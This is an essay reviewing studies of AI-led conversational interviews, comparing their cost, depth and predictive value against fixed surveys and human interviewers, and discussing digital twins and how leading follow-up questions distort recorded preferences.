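Writing a fixed survey takes skill, but once the questions work, nobody has to change them. An AI interviewer needs a topic guide, a prompt and a lot of testing. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes this work for interviews about migration in Germany. In trial runs, the voice interviewer interrupted people who were still thinking. Research assistants posed as difficult respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the conversation. Shortly before the interviews were due to start, OpenAI released GPT-5, and the researchers tried it with the prompts they had written for GPT-4o. It strayed from the subject and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they kept GPT-4o. Any team that switches models will probably have to repeat some of this work.

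Researchers usually pay respondents for their time, and speaking is much faster than typing. In the German interviews, people who spoke produced an average of 609 words, about twice as many as people who typed, and took less time. But most people who could choose picked typing, and those who had to speak were the most likely to drop out.

Unusable interviews raise the cost of a study. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to an interview but could analyse only 571. Respondents had to type in an ID number by hand, and for about a quarter of them the researchers could not match the interview to the survey answers. Most of the other losses were people who didn't finish. If a team pays everyone who starts, each usable interview at this rate of loss costs about 1.8 times the payment per person (1,039 ÷ 571). The researchers could have avoided the ID problem by linking the records automatically,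 but dropout is harder to prevent.

Software fees vary widely. Commercial platforms charge for each interview. A team can instead run open-source software, such as the system described in *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026). That system works with language models on the team's own computers, but someone has to set it up and provide the hardware.

Somebody has to turn interview transcripts into findings, which a survey of tick-box questions doesn't require. Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, collected about 300,000 words from 395 people, which would take 20 hours to read once at 250 words a minute. Wuttke and colleagues divided their transcripts into 16,034 short segments and had a language model label each one by topic and type of argument, and then trained researchers checked the labels. Checking every segment would take about 45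 hours at ten seconds each. A fixed survey with open questions also requires this work, though usually on less text.

Finally, adaptive interviews make people's answers harder to compare. If an interviewer asks one person "Did the price put you off?" and another "What put you off?", a count of how many people mentioned price means little. Gårdhus and colleagues' system reduces the problem by asking everyone the same main questions, word for word, and letting the language model write only the follow-ups. Researchers can then compare answers to the main questions as they would in a survey, as long as earlier follow-ups haven't influenced those answers.

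### The experiment with homeowners

Deng and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They recruited homeowners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to an AI-led interview (139 people in the final sample) or fixed open questions (154). Professional interviewers questioned another 24 people, recruited separately, so the comparison with human interviewers isn't randomised.

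For each of the four topics, the fixed group saw prewritten questions, some with a list of points to include. The AI interviewer received those points as its objective and chose its own questions. The human interviewers had both the questions and the objective.

GPT-4o then scored the transcripts against a list of themes drawn from those objectives, such as what had made the person want new windows. It also rated the depth of each theme from 1, for a bare mention, to 4. For example, someone who named cost and quality as their main criteria got a 1, while someone who explained that they would pay more for windows that could withstand a hurricane got a 4. The next table shows the averages, with depth in brackets.

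| | AI-led | Fixed | Human-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minutes the participant spoke** | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| **Words the participant spoke** | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| **Separate answers** | 30.5 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| **Themes: feelings about windows and doors (of 3)** | 2.94 (2.51) | 2.94 (2.53) | 2.92 (2.96) |
| **Themes: how they chose and bought (of 9)** | 7.29 (2.56) | 5.90 (2.31) | 6.08 (2.46) |
| **Themes: awareness of the brand (of 4)** | 3.32 (2.25) | 1.73 (2.14) | 1.79 (1.99) |
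| **Themes: opinion of the brand (of 6)** | 5.88 (2.71) | 5.52 (2.55) | 5.12 (2.38) |

The AI-led interviews covered more themes than the fixed questions on three of the four topics. This held after the researchers adjusted for word count, so the extra themes didn't come only from longer answers. The gains in depth were small, at most a quarter of a point. Participants enjoyed the two formats about equally.

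The AI interviewer also collected about 30 answers from each participant, compared with eight in the fixed group, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of adapting the questions from the benefit of asking more of them. The number of questions seems to matter, because on the first topic, where the researchers limited the AI interview to three turns, it did no better than the fixed questions. A fixed survey with 30 well-chosen open questions might have closed much of the gap, although it would have asked many people things they had already answered.

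The themes also came from the interview guide, so a high score mainly means that an interviewer got through the guide. This may explain why the human interviewers drew out the most words but covered fewer themes than the AI. According to software that analysed the recordings, people sounded more positive and energetic with the human interviewers, but sounded the same with the AI as with a fixed list of questions.

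### Counting what customers need

Companies run such interviews mostly to learn what customers need, so Deng and colleagues also counted needs. They defined a need as an underlying benefit the customer wants, such as being confident that new windows will lower energy bills. GPT-4o extracted the needs from each transcript, and a program grouped similar ones, which left 252 needs across the study.

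| | AI-led | Fixed | Human-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interviews** | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| **Distinct needs found** | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| **Needs per interview** | 7.48 | 5.01 | 7.08 |
| **Distinct needs in 24 interviews** | 111.5 | 75.9 | 109.0 |

To compare the methods at the same number of interviews, the researchers repeatedly drew 24 at random from each of the larger groups and averaged the results. The AI and human interviewers found about the same number of needs, and the fixed questions found about a third fewer. Over the whole study, the AI-led interviews missed 14 of the 252 needs, while the fixed questions missed 64.

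The total of 252 is probably too high. The ten most common needs that all three groups mentioned include "Access to affordable window and door replacement options", "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement" and "Cost-efficient window and door replacements", which a product manager would call one need. The program grouped needs by similarity of wording, so people who had more chances to rephrase a point in a longer interview could add to the count without adding anything new. This could have inflated the AI's lead. The most common need found only in AI-led interviews was an unsurprising one, "Preference for quality and price balance".

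The fixed questions elicited slightly more needs per 100 words spoken than the AI-led interviews, 0.82 compared with 0.79. The AI-led interviews elicited more needs per person because people talked for longer. Getting more from each person is still useful when recruitment is expensive.

### Working out the cost again

Deng and colleagues calculated the cost per need by multiplying the number of interviews by the price of one, then dividing by the number of distinct needs. An AI-led interview cost $33.33, made up of $10 for the participant, $3.33 for Prolific and $20 for the interview platform. A human-led interview cost $163.33, with $150 for the interviewer's time instead of the platform fee.

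The fixed group's cost includes the same $20 platform fee as the AI group's. Using one platform for both groups made the experiment fair, but someone who only wants to ask fixed questions doesn't need an AI interviewer. Without the fee, a fixed interview costs $13.33. The AI fee could also fall, particularly for a team that runs its own software. The table shows the original figures first, then the figures without the fee.

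| Format | Cost per need, all interviews | Cost per need, first 24 | Cost of each further need |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-led, $20 fee** | 139 × $33.33 ÷ 238 = $19 | $7 | $30 |
| **Fixed, $20 fee** | 154 × $33.33 ÷ 188 = $27 | $11 | $39 |
| **Human-led** | 24 × $163.33 ÷ 109 = $36 | $36 | – |
| **Fixed, no fee** | 154 × $13.33 ÷ 188 = $11 | $4 | $15 |
| **AI-led, no fee** | 139 × $13.33 ÷ 238 = $8 | $3 | $12 |

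If only the fixed interviews had no fee, the ranking would reverse, with fixed interviews costing $11 per need found and AI-led interviews $19. If the AI fee also fell to almost nothing, AI-led interviews would be cheaper again, at about $8 per need. With no fee for fixed interviews, the two formats break even at an AI fee of about $5.40 per interview. A fee of zero is optimistic for either format, because someone has to host the questions and transcribe the answers.

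As the last two columns show, a method's cost per need depends on the number of interviews, because each new interview mostly repeats what earlier ones found. The first 24 AI-led interviews cost $800 and found 111.5 needs, or $7 per need. The next 115 cost $3,833 and added 126.5 needs, or $30 per need. At 24 interviews each, the AI's cost per need was about a fifth of the human interviewers'. The published comparison of $19 for the AI with $36 for human interviewers understates this advantage, because the AI figure includes the 115 later interviews and the human group stopped at 24.

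The human group also spent less than the others, about $3,900 compared with $4,600 for the AI group, because some people missed their appointments and the researchers completed only 24 of the 30 planned interviews. The other six would have made little difference to the ranking, since at about seven needs per interview they could have added at most 42, and the gap was 129.

It is harder to estimate how many needs a company would find if it spent the AI group's whole budget on fixed questions without the fee. That would pay for about 347 interviews, but Deng and colleagues ran only 154. They found 76 needs at 24 interviews and 188 at 154, and two simple curves that fit these results give very different forecasts. If the number of needs keeps growing in proportion to $n^{0.49}$, where $n$ is the number of interviews, 347 interviews would yield about 280, well above the AI's 238. If it approaches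 a ceiling exponentially, they would yield just under 200. We would expect the second curve if some needs only come up when an interviewer follows up. A company could test which curve is closer by running more fixed interviews until new ones no longer add needs.

None of these figures includes the labour of designing the interviews or checking the results. They also count every need equally, although one that leads to a better window may be worth more than a hundred versions of the request for a lower price.

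### Richer interviews, equally good predictions

Deng and colleagues also tested whether AI-led interviews make it easier to predict what people do next. They built a digital twin of each participant in the AI-led and fixed groups by giving a language model that person's demographics, interview and answers to some personality questions. The twin predicted how the person had rated two mailed advertisements and two commercials, and how they had ranked claims about windows. None of this material had come up in the interviews.

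To score the ratings, the researchers divided the average error by 4, the largest possible error on a five-point scale, and subtracted the result from 1. Twins from AI-led interviews scored 0.743 and twins from fixed interviews scored 0.742, so both were off by about one point on average. Agreement on the rankings was also nearly identical, at 0.345 and 0.344, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

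Interviews of either kind added little. Twins that had only demographics scored 0.731 in the AI-led group and 0.726 in the fixed group. Adding the interview and personality questions raised the AI-led score to 0.743. Adding the person's reaction to one similar advertisement then raised it to 0.787, which reduced the error almost four times as much. Asking about an advertisement is therefore more useful for predicting reactions to advertisements, and a fixed survey can do that.

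One reason for the errors is that people's reactions to the advertisements often depended on things there was no reason to cover in an interview about windows. The twins also reasoned differently from the people they imitated. A 72-year-old participant ranked reducing draughts first, saying that at that age it hardly mattered if a window lasted another 30 years. The twin had the participant's age but put durability first because "at this stage in my life, I want things that last". Another language model rated participants' comments on the mailed advertisements at 1.31 and their twins' at 2.18, on a scale from 0 (gut reaction) to 4 (careful analysis). People are asked to reflect in an interview, so more interviewing may not help predict a reaction that takes two seconds.

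A single experiment on advertisements for windows can't settle the matter, and the broader evidence from tests on people's own choices is also mixed.

### Interview quality in other fields

AI interviews are much cheaper than human ones. Anthropic ran nearly 81,000 interviews with its AI interviewer, according to Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (2026). At $150 each, human interviewers would have charged about $12 million for them. But *Can AI interview?* (2026) argues that the saving depends on the interviews being good enough.

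Chopra and Haaland used GPT-4 to interview Americans who didn't own shares about why they didn't, in typed conversations that lasted about 30 minutes. More than 95% of participants answered every question, although they didn't have to, and 53% said they would rather have an AI interviewer than a human one. The researchers estimate that their method reduces the cost and time of human interviews by at least a factor of ten. Deng and colleagues' figures imply a factor of five, or twelve without the platform fee, which was most of what they paid for an AI-led interview.

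In a revised version of the paper, Chopra and Haaland report that the first reasons people gave differed systematically from those they gave later. People's general picture of how investing works tended to emerge only after several questions. This is evidence that one open question misses part of what people think, but it doesn't show that the questions have to adapt, since people may just need time to explain their thinking.

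To test a longer fixed survey, the researchers later asked 384 people six open questions modelled on the interview guide, according to the study's registration (Chopra and Haaland, 2025). They conclude that AI-led interviews reveal more than standard open questions. However, the interviews averaged about 18 questions, three times as many as the survey. The two groups also took part more than a year apart, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the groups, so changes in the stock market or in who signed up could explain some of the difference.

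Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel found that people wrote 142% more words in AI interviews than in ordinary text boxes, according to a summary of their work by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2025). Doctoral students in sociology judged the interviews comparable to those of an average human expert also using a chat window. Typing handicaps a human interviewer, so the result is little evidence of how the AI would compare with the same expert in person, though Deng and colleagues cite a later version of the study in which sociologists rated spoken AI interviews close to face-to-face ones. In another experiment, with 2,243 US adults, AI interviews about immigration and tariffs drew much more detailed answers than traditional surveys, according to Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*.

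Word counts can be misleading. In a pilot by Gårdhus and colleagues, trained human interviewers and an AI questioned 40 students by chat about how they sought help at university. The AI-led interviews produced more text overall, but only because the AI wrote its questions faster and could fit in more of them. Answers to individual questions were 38% longer with the human interviewers and slightly more specific (3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.5), though neither difference was statistically significant. The AI was a small open-source model, already old by 2026, so a current model would probably do better.

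An AI interviewer that doesn't follow up on surprising or unclear answers is little better than a fixed list of open questions, and it costs more. The pilot study *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared five interviews by GPT-4 with six by students. The AI broke the interviewing guidelines 72 times per interview, and the students 64 times. The students mostly failed to repeat answers back to check that they had understood. The AI accounted for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer, although it had followed up well in earlier tests with a slightly different prompt. Assessors rated the answers from both sets of interviews about equally good, but eleven interviews are too few to detect any but the largest differences.

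Wuttke and colleagues' 2026 study shows best what free conversation can add to a survey. After each interview about migration, people completed the full set of migration questions from Germany's main election study. Supporters of two centrist parties gave fairly similar answers on a scale from 1 (make immigration easier) to 11 (restrict it), with averages of 5.2 for the Social Democrats and 6.6 for the Free Democrats. In the interviews, however, social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters talked about, compared with 9% for the Free Democrats' supporters. A politician who knew only the survey averages might expect the same argument to persuade both groups.

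The study had no group that answered fixed open questions, so one or two text boxes might have revealed the same difference. Respondents found the interview more engaging than the survey and said it captured their views better, but many, especially those who had typed, would rather take the survey next time. Typed answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange. Chopra and Haaland saw no such decline in typed interviews that lasted more than twice as long, so fatigue may depend on the topic, the payment or who takes part.

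### Where a fixed survey is better

Wuttke and colleagues recommend fixed surveys for recording simple facts, estimating how many people hold a view, and tracking a few familiar attitudes over time.

Interviews are a poor way to measure how many people have a need, because they record what people happen to bring up. In Deng and colleagues' study, the need for affordable windows came up 59 times in 317 interviews. Surely far more than 19% of homeowners care whether windows are affordable, but most of the others didn't mention it, or put it in words that the program counted as a different need. To learn how many people care, a researcher has to ask everyone the same question.

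Fixed surveys also make it affordable to ask enough people for a precise estimate. At the rate Deng and colleagues paid, $10 for half an hour plus a third of that to Prolific, a two-minute survey of tick-box questions costs about 89 cents per person. With $5,000, a company can pay for 150 AI-led interviews or about 5,600 short surveys. If half the population wants a feature, a random sample of 150 people gives an estimate accurate to within about 8 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, while a random sample of 5,600 narrows that to 1.3 points.

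To measure trends, a survey has to ask the same question every year. An interviewer that runs on a newer model may ask different follow-ups, as GPT-5 did in the German trial runs. If it does, researchers can't tell whether answers changed because public opinion changed or because the questions did. Staying on the same model helps only while its provider keeps it available, unless the team runs the model itself.

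A survey is also enough when the options are already known. If an assistant can keep health details for a day, for a month, or until the user deletes them, a designer who wants to find the most popular default needs only one question with three answers. An interview would be useful before the designer chooses those options, because it could show that some people care less about how long the assistant keeps the details than about who else can see the screen.

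Chopra and Haaland used interviews to find an idea to test, and a fixed survey to measure how common it was. Their interviews suggested that many people without shares think of investing as something that takes active involvement. They then put fixed questions about this belief to 1,000 people, half of whom owned shares, and found that the belief differed systematically between owners and non-owners.

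## Testing the finished model against the person's own choices

A model may be wrong about what a person would choose even if the interviewer covered every theme in its guide and she approved the profile it produced. To test this, an evaluator has the model predict some choices she has made and counts how many it gets right. That count is hard to interpret by itself. People agree about many things, so a model can often be right about someone without having learned anything about her.

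### What to compare the model with

The test needs held-out choices, which are the person's decisions that weren't used to build the model. They should resemble the decisions the model will be used for. If an assistant will handle secrets at Martin's office, the evaluator should ask Martin about new cases involving secrets, not whether he considers himself discreet.

If he makes these choices after the interview, the interview may have influenced them, which was a possible problem in Blair and colleagues' study of the farm worker. If he makes them before, they may influence what he says in the interview. An evaluator can collect half the choices before the interview and half after, then check whether the model scores differently on the two halves.

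The evaluator then compares the model's score with at least four others.

| Comparison | How to get it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| **No-information model** | Give the same language model the same questions and nothing about the person | What the model can guess about anybody |
| **Majority baseline** | Predict that each person will answer as most of the others did | How far agreement between people explains the score |
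| **Fixed follow-ups** | Replace the adaptive follow-ups with fixed ones that take about as long to answer | Whether adapting the questions helped, or only asking more of them |
| **Retest** | Ask the person the same test questions again about two weeks later | How well she agrees with herself, which is a rough ceiling |

Suppose 50 people each make 20 yes-or-no choices about when an assistant may reveal a secret, 1,000 choices in all. A model built from their interviews predicts 800 of them correctly. An accuracy of 80% sounds good until the evaluator works out the majority baseline, which gets 780 right. Two weeks later, people repeat 900 of their original answers. The interviews have therefore closed only a sixth of the gap between the majority baseline and the retest:

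$$\frac{\text{model}-\text{majority}}{\text{retest}-\text{majority}}=\frac{80-78}{90-78}\approx 0.17$$

Some researchers instead divide the model's accuracy by the retest figure. That gives 80 ÷ 90 = 89%, but the majority baseline would score 87% on the same measure.

It also helps to look at the 220 choices in which people went against the majority, since predicting those is the reason to interview anyone. Suppose the model departs from the majority answer 100 times and gets 20 more choices right than the majority baseline. It then correctly predicts 60 of the 220 unusual choices and misjudges 40 ordinary ones that the baseline had right. If wrongly revealing a secret does more harm than wrongly keeping one, the designer also needs to know how many of the 40 mistakes were of each kind.

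### An hour of interview and 25 dilemmas

Su and colleagues ran every part of this test except the retest. Their 46 participants typed answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour. The interviewer asked ten open questions on set subjects, including fears, value conflicts and coping with stress. It then asked three to five adaptive follow-ups and wrote a summary of the person. Participants also answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling plans. Most offered three or four options. GPT-5 then predicted each person's answers.

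| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Nothing about the person** | 39.2% |
| **Ten core answers** | 39.5% |
| **Core answers and adaptive follow-ups** | 40.0% |
| **The interviewer's summary** | 38.8% |
| **Majority baseline** | 40.7% |

The predictor scored 0.8 percentage points higher with the full interview than with no information. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.1, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. Narrowing that range to one point either way would take nearly 500 people. A second predictor, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 Pro, scored lower with the full interview (35.7%) than without it (37.2%).

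The study also shows why an evaluator needs both baselines. With only one, the result for either of the study's two groups could have been reported as a success or a failure, depending on the baseline chosen. Among the 20 people recruited in 2025, the interview-based predictions beat the majority baseline by 4.1 points but trailed the no-information model by 2.9. Among the 26 recruited in 2026, they beat the no-information model by 3.7 points but trailed the majority baseline by 2.4.

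The 26 people in the second group also answered four fixed follow-up questions. GPT-5 did about as well with the fixed follow-ups (39.4%) as with the adaptive ones (40.2%). The adaptive version did better for 12 people and the fixed version for 14.

### What the transcripts lacked

A wrong prediction can mean that the interview missed something or that the model misread the transcript. To tell these apart, Su and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the transcripts twice, using the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas.

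The first audit examined the 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 had made from full interviews. It used the transcript, the person's real answer, the prediction and GPT-5's reasons for it to assign each error to one of four causes.

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| **The transcript contained nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the other options** | 85.0% |
| **GPT-5 overlooked the relevant passage** | 3.8% |
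| **GPT-5 failed to combine evidence from several answers** | 4.4% |
| **GPT-5 found the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion** | 6.8% |

If these labels are right, a perfect reader of the same transcripts could have corrected 68 errors, raising accuracy on these questions from 42% to 51%. That would be a useful improvement, but nearly half the predictions would still have been wrong.

In 60% of the cases assigned to the first cause, the auditor found something relevant in the transcript, but it didn't settle the matter. For example, someone might say that loyalty matters to her. That is relevant to the friend who keeps cancelling, but it doesn't show whether she would talk to the friend or stop making plans. When GPT-5 made reasoning errors, it tended to predict that people would repair the friendship when they had chosen to pull away.

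In the first audit, Claude found supporting evidence for 63% of a sample of 60 correct predictions, compared with 15% of the wrong ones. An auditor who knows the right answer can easily find evidence for it in hindsight, so the answers and predictions were hidden in the second audit. For each of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, Claude judged whether the transcript contained relevant evidence and, if so, which option it favoured.

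Claude found some evidence in 52% of the combinations, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only nine. The evidence barely helped GPT-5, which was right 43.1% of the time when there was some and 41.0% when there was none. Where Claude found evidence, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's answer 35% of the time, while the majority answer matched it 48% of the time. Guessing the majority answer would therefore have been more accurate in these cases than following the transcript.

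The same transcripts were more useful for guessing personality. Participants had reported their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 personality categories. Given two guesses, GPT-5 named the right type for 32.6% of people from the core answers and for 54.3% when it also had the adaptive follow-ups. In the second group, it was right about 17 of the 26 people with adaptive follow-ups and 12 with fixed ones. This is one of the few results that favour adaptive questions for prediction, although the researchers treated predicting personality as a secondary task.

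Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not decision rules. Their evidence is weaker for traits than for decisions. The adaptive follow-ups raised the match on the Big Five, the traits that psychologists measure most often, only from 60.4% to 61.7%, which could easily be chance. Some participants had also reported two Myers-Briggs types, which made them easier to match.

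The comparison of follow-ups also has weaknesses. People answered the fixed follow-ups after the dilemmas, which may have affected what they said, and these answers were typically about a quarter shorter than the adaptive ones. Language models also assigned all the audit labels, and no human checked which of the conflicting labels were right. A second model, from OpenAI, agreed with Claude on 91% of the errors and attributed errors to missing evidence even more often. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, but both models could be wrong in the same way.

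The missing retest is a more serious limitation. The 25 dilemmas included five pairs that posed the same trade-off, such as a smaller reward now against a larger one later, in different settings. People took the same side in both settings only a third of the time. Their answers may have been too unstable for any interview to predict, or the change of setting may have mattered to them, in which case their choices followed rules that the researchers hadn't thought of. A retest with identical questions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

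### Two-hour interviews and better predictions

The most encouraging results come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Their AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, following a 99-item script on their life stories, work, health and politics and asking an average of 82 follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and played five games for real money, such as deciding how to split $5 with a stranger. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later.

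The original version used GPT-4o to predict the answers. The figures below come from a November 2026 revision that used Claude Opus 5.5. For the games, the figures are average errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy on the GSS | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| **Most common answer (average choice for the games)** | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| **Demographics** | 60.4% | 0.27 |
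| **Interview** | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| **The person's answers to other survey questions** | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| **Interview and survey answers** | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| **The person's own retest** | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the GSS, the interviews closed half the gap between the most common answer and the retest (10.1 of 20.2 points), far more than in Su and colleagues' study. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported the original result as 85% of the accuracy with which participants replicated their own answers. With the revised figures, guessing the most common answer every time would score 75% on that measure, so "half the gap" better shows what the interviews added.

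However, a person's answers to other fixed survey questions predicted their GSS answers as well as the interviews did, and participants typically needed only 55 minutes for all the surveys, games and experiments together. The fixed survey had the advantage of resembling the test. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against the answers people gave two weeks later, the interview scored 0.85 points higher than the survey. Predictions that used both were the most accurate.

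An interviewer may also need less than two hours. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, equivalent to cutting the interview to 24 minutes, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. About three quarters of the improvement over always guessing the most common answer remained. The researchers did not compare adaptive with fixed follow-ups, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the 82 questions the interviewer invented.

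### How much the interview had already covered

A model can predict a person's answer by finding it in the interview transcript. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to the original study in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, pointing out that readers couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

The revised version partly answers it. Park and colleagues removed 27 of the 177 GSS questions because the interview script contained nearly the same questions. With those questions included, the interview's accuracy would have been 72.4% rather than 69.4%. They then had Claude search 200 transcripts for answers to the remaining 150 questions. On average, participants had stated the answers to 10.5% of these questions outright, and had stated or implied the answers to 41.4%. For example, one participant had mentioned being on disability benefits for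 about 17 years, which implied the answer to a question about whether they had a supervisor at work.

In their interviews, people stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but to only about a quarter of those about political, social or moral attitudes. The objection is partly right, and the 69.4% shouldn't be read as how accurately the model predicts people's values. But on questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied, predictions from interviews were still about 5 points more accurate than those from demographics. Park and colleagues haven't made the transcripts public, so outside researchers can't check which answers were labelled as stated or implied.

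Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on new questions. The twins' human counterparts had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic choices. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes. On the measure Deng and colleagues used for the homeowners, where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. Twins given only demographic information scored 0.746, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

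Almost all of the twins' advantage over random answers came from the model's general information about people. The twins were based on questionnaires, so the study doesn't test interviews, but it does show that a great deal of personal information can add very little when the topic changes.

The twins looked better when Peng and colleagues tested whether they could tell people apart. The researchers calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' for each outcome. It averaged 0.20 for twins given all the personal information, 0.145 for those given only demographics and 0.08 for those given none. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

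An evaluator has to calculate this correlation across people, one question at a time. Park and colleagues' original study calculated it across questions, one person at a time, but this can produce a high correlation even for a model with no information about individuals. If nearly everyone likes holidays and dislikes tax forms, such a model will rank the two correctly for each person without being able to predict who likes holidays more than other people do.

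Peng and colleagues also describe five distortions in the twins, which were too alike, relied on demographic stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed political biases and behaved more rationally than people do. Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions. Their demographic simulations gave the model's generic answer 75% of the time and the real person's answer 61% of the time. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers gave the generic answer 64% of the time and the real person's answer 73% of the time, but they were still excessively rational in the money games, with no improvement.

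### Beating human judges

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) report an apparent success for interviews in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*. Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and answered 35 interview questions about what they found beautiful. The system learned from the interview and 255 of the ratings, then predicted the other 45 with an average error of 0.549 points. Other participants studied the same ratings and a summary of the interview, then made their own predictions. The system beat the best of five human judges for 22 of the 30 people.

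The interview contributed little to this result. An image-recognition model trained only on the ratings had an average error of 0.561 and also beat the best human judge for 22 of the 30 people. The full system had an error of 0.552 without the interview and 0.549 with it. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because the system did significantly better than the image model only when it had the interview. But a difference of 0.003 can make a result statistically significant and still be too small to matter to anyone choosing a photograph.

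Human judges were also easy to beat. Their errors leaned towards their own ratings, so someone who loved a photograph tended to overestimate the rating of a person who liked it less. A model compared only with human judges may therefore look accurate just because people are bad at setting aside their own taste.

The system's predictions were closer to people's original ratings than the ratings those people gave when they saw the photographs again more than two weeks later. Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person can later. Random variation in the ratings could also explain the result. Suppose each rating is the person's steady taste plus some random variation, depending on mood or attention. Two ratings of the same photograph then differ because both vary, while a perfect prediction of the steady taste is off only by the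 variation in the original rating. If the variations are independent and equally large, the gap between the two ratings is typically $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times the prediction's error.

If a woman choosing between two options picks her usual one 90% of the time, her choices on a test and a retest will match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, but a model that always predicts her usual option will be right 90% of the time. Retest agreement is therefore only a rough ceiling on a model's accuracy, and a model that exceeds it doesn't necessarily predict her choices better than she could herself.

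### Why the results differ

Interviews improved predictions much more in Park and colleagues' study than in Su and colleagues', where they barely helped. Interview length is unlikely to explain the difference, because Park and colleagues still got most of the improvement from a fifth of each transcript. It is also unlikely that Su and colleagues' model was too weak, because GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5, reached 65.6% on the GSS from the interviews, compared with 56.2% from demographics.

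The choice of prediction task probably matters more. The best evidence comes from Park and colleagues' study, where the same transcripts helped models predict survey answers but not choices in the money games. Claude found some basis for inferring 41.4% of people's GSS answers, but only 5.5% of their choices in the games. People had talked for two hours about their families, jobs and politics, but said hardly anything relevant to how they would split $5 with a stranger. Su and colleagues' dilemmas also had little to do with their interviews about fears and life stories, and Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new topics.

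The kind of outcome may matter as well as its distance from the interview. Someone can report her job or her view of the courts from memory, but in a dilemma she has to give up one thing she values for another, and in a game for money she faces a temptation that she doesn't face when talking about generosity. Other studies are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions of which AI responses they would rate highly, and Li and colleagues' questions did not significantly improve on written descriptions in the moral task. Since the outcomes furthest from the interviews were often also choices between values, these studies can't show how much each factor contributes.

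This suggests asking people about specific trade-offs rather than asking them to describe themselves. Knowing that Martin says he values privacy does little to help a model predict whether he thinks an assistant should report a colleague who drinks at lunch and then operates a forklift. His answer about the drowsy driver is much more useful. Similarly, in Deng and colleagues' study, a person's reaction to one similar advertisement improved predictions more than the interview and personality questions did. Most of the accuracy of Abe and colleagues' system came from ratings of other photographs.

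Su and colleagues also recommend short scenarios with the same kind of trade-off as the decisions to be predicted, and questions about what people have done rather than what they believe in. Their own fixed follow-ups, which asked about forced compromises and broken rules, were a step in that direction. GPT-5 cited those answers in 59% of its predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, but its accuracy didn't improve. They think the questions have to be even closer to the decisions being predicted, but they haven't tested this.

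An interview that asked the test questions themselves would be a fixed survey, so specific questions are only worth asking if a few of them predict many other choices. To check this before relying on the model, a designer could ask people about ten trade-offs involving secrets at work, then test the model on their answers to ten new ones of the same kind, ten about secrets between friends and ten about money. If the model beats the majority baseline only on the new questions about secrets at work, it has learned how people want an assistant to treat those secrets, and she shouldn't use it for anything else.

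## How the interviewer's questions distort the record

A model can also predict badly because the interviewer recorded the wrong preference. Martin's profile may contain a rule he doesn't hold, even though the interview didn't change what he wants. This is a recording error, a gap between what a person wants and what the interview records. It differs from an induced shift, where the interview changes what the person wants. Recording errors are hard to notice because they can occur even when the interviewer asks reasonable questions and correctly hears honest answers.

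### Follow-ups that suggest an answer

Suppose Joanna, one of Martin's colleagues, also wants the assistant to keep the job search secret. The interviewer asks, "So protecting people's privacy is important to you?" She says yes, as almost anyone would, and the interviewer records privacy as her principle. If it had asked "Why?", she would have explained that she doesn't trust this particular manager and wouldn't mind if the assistant told a friend.

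A designer can instruct the interviewer not to suggest a reason before the person has given one. A second language model can also check each question for reasons or values that the person hasn't mentioned. "Why?" and "What would change your answer?" both pass that check.

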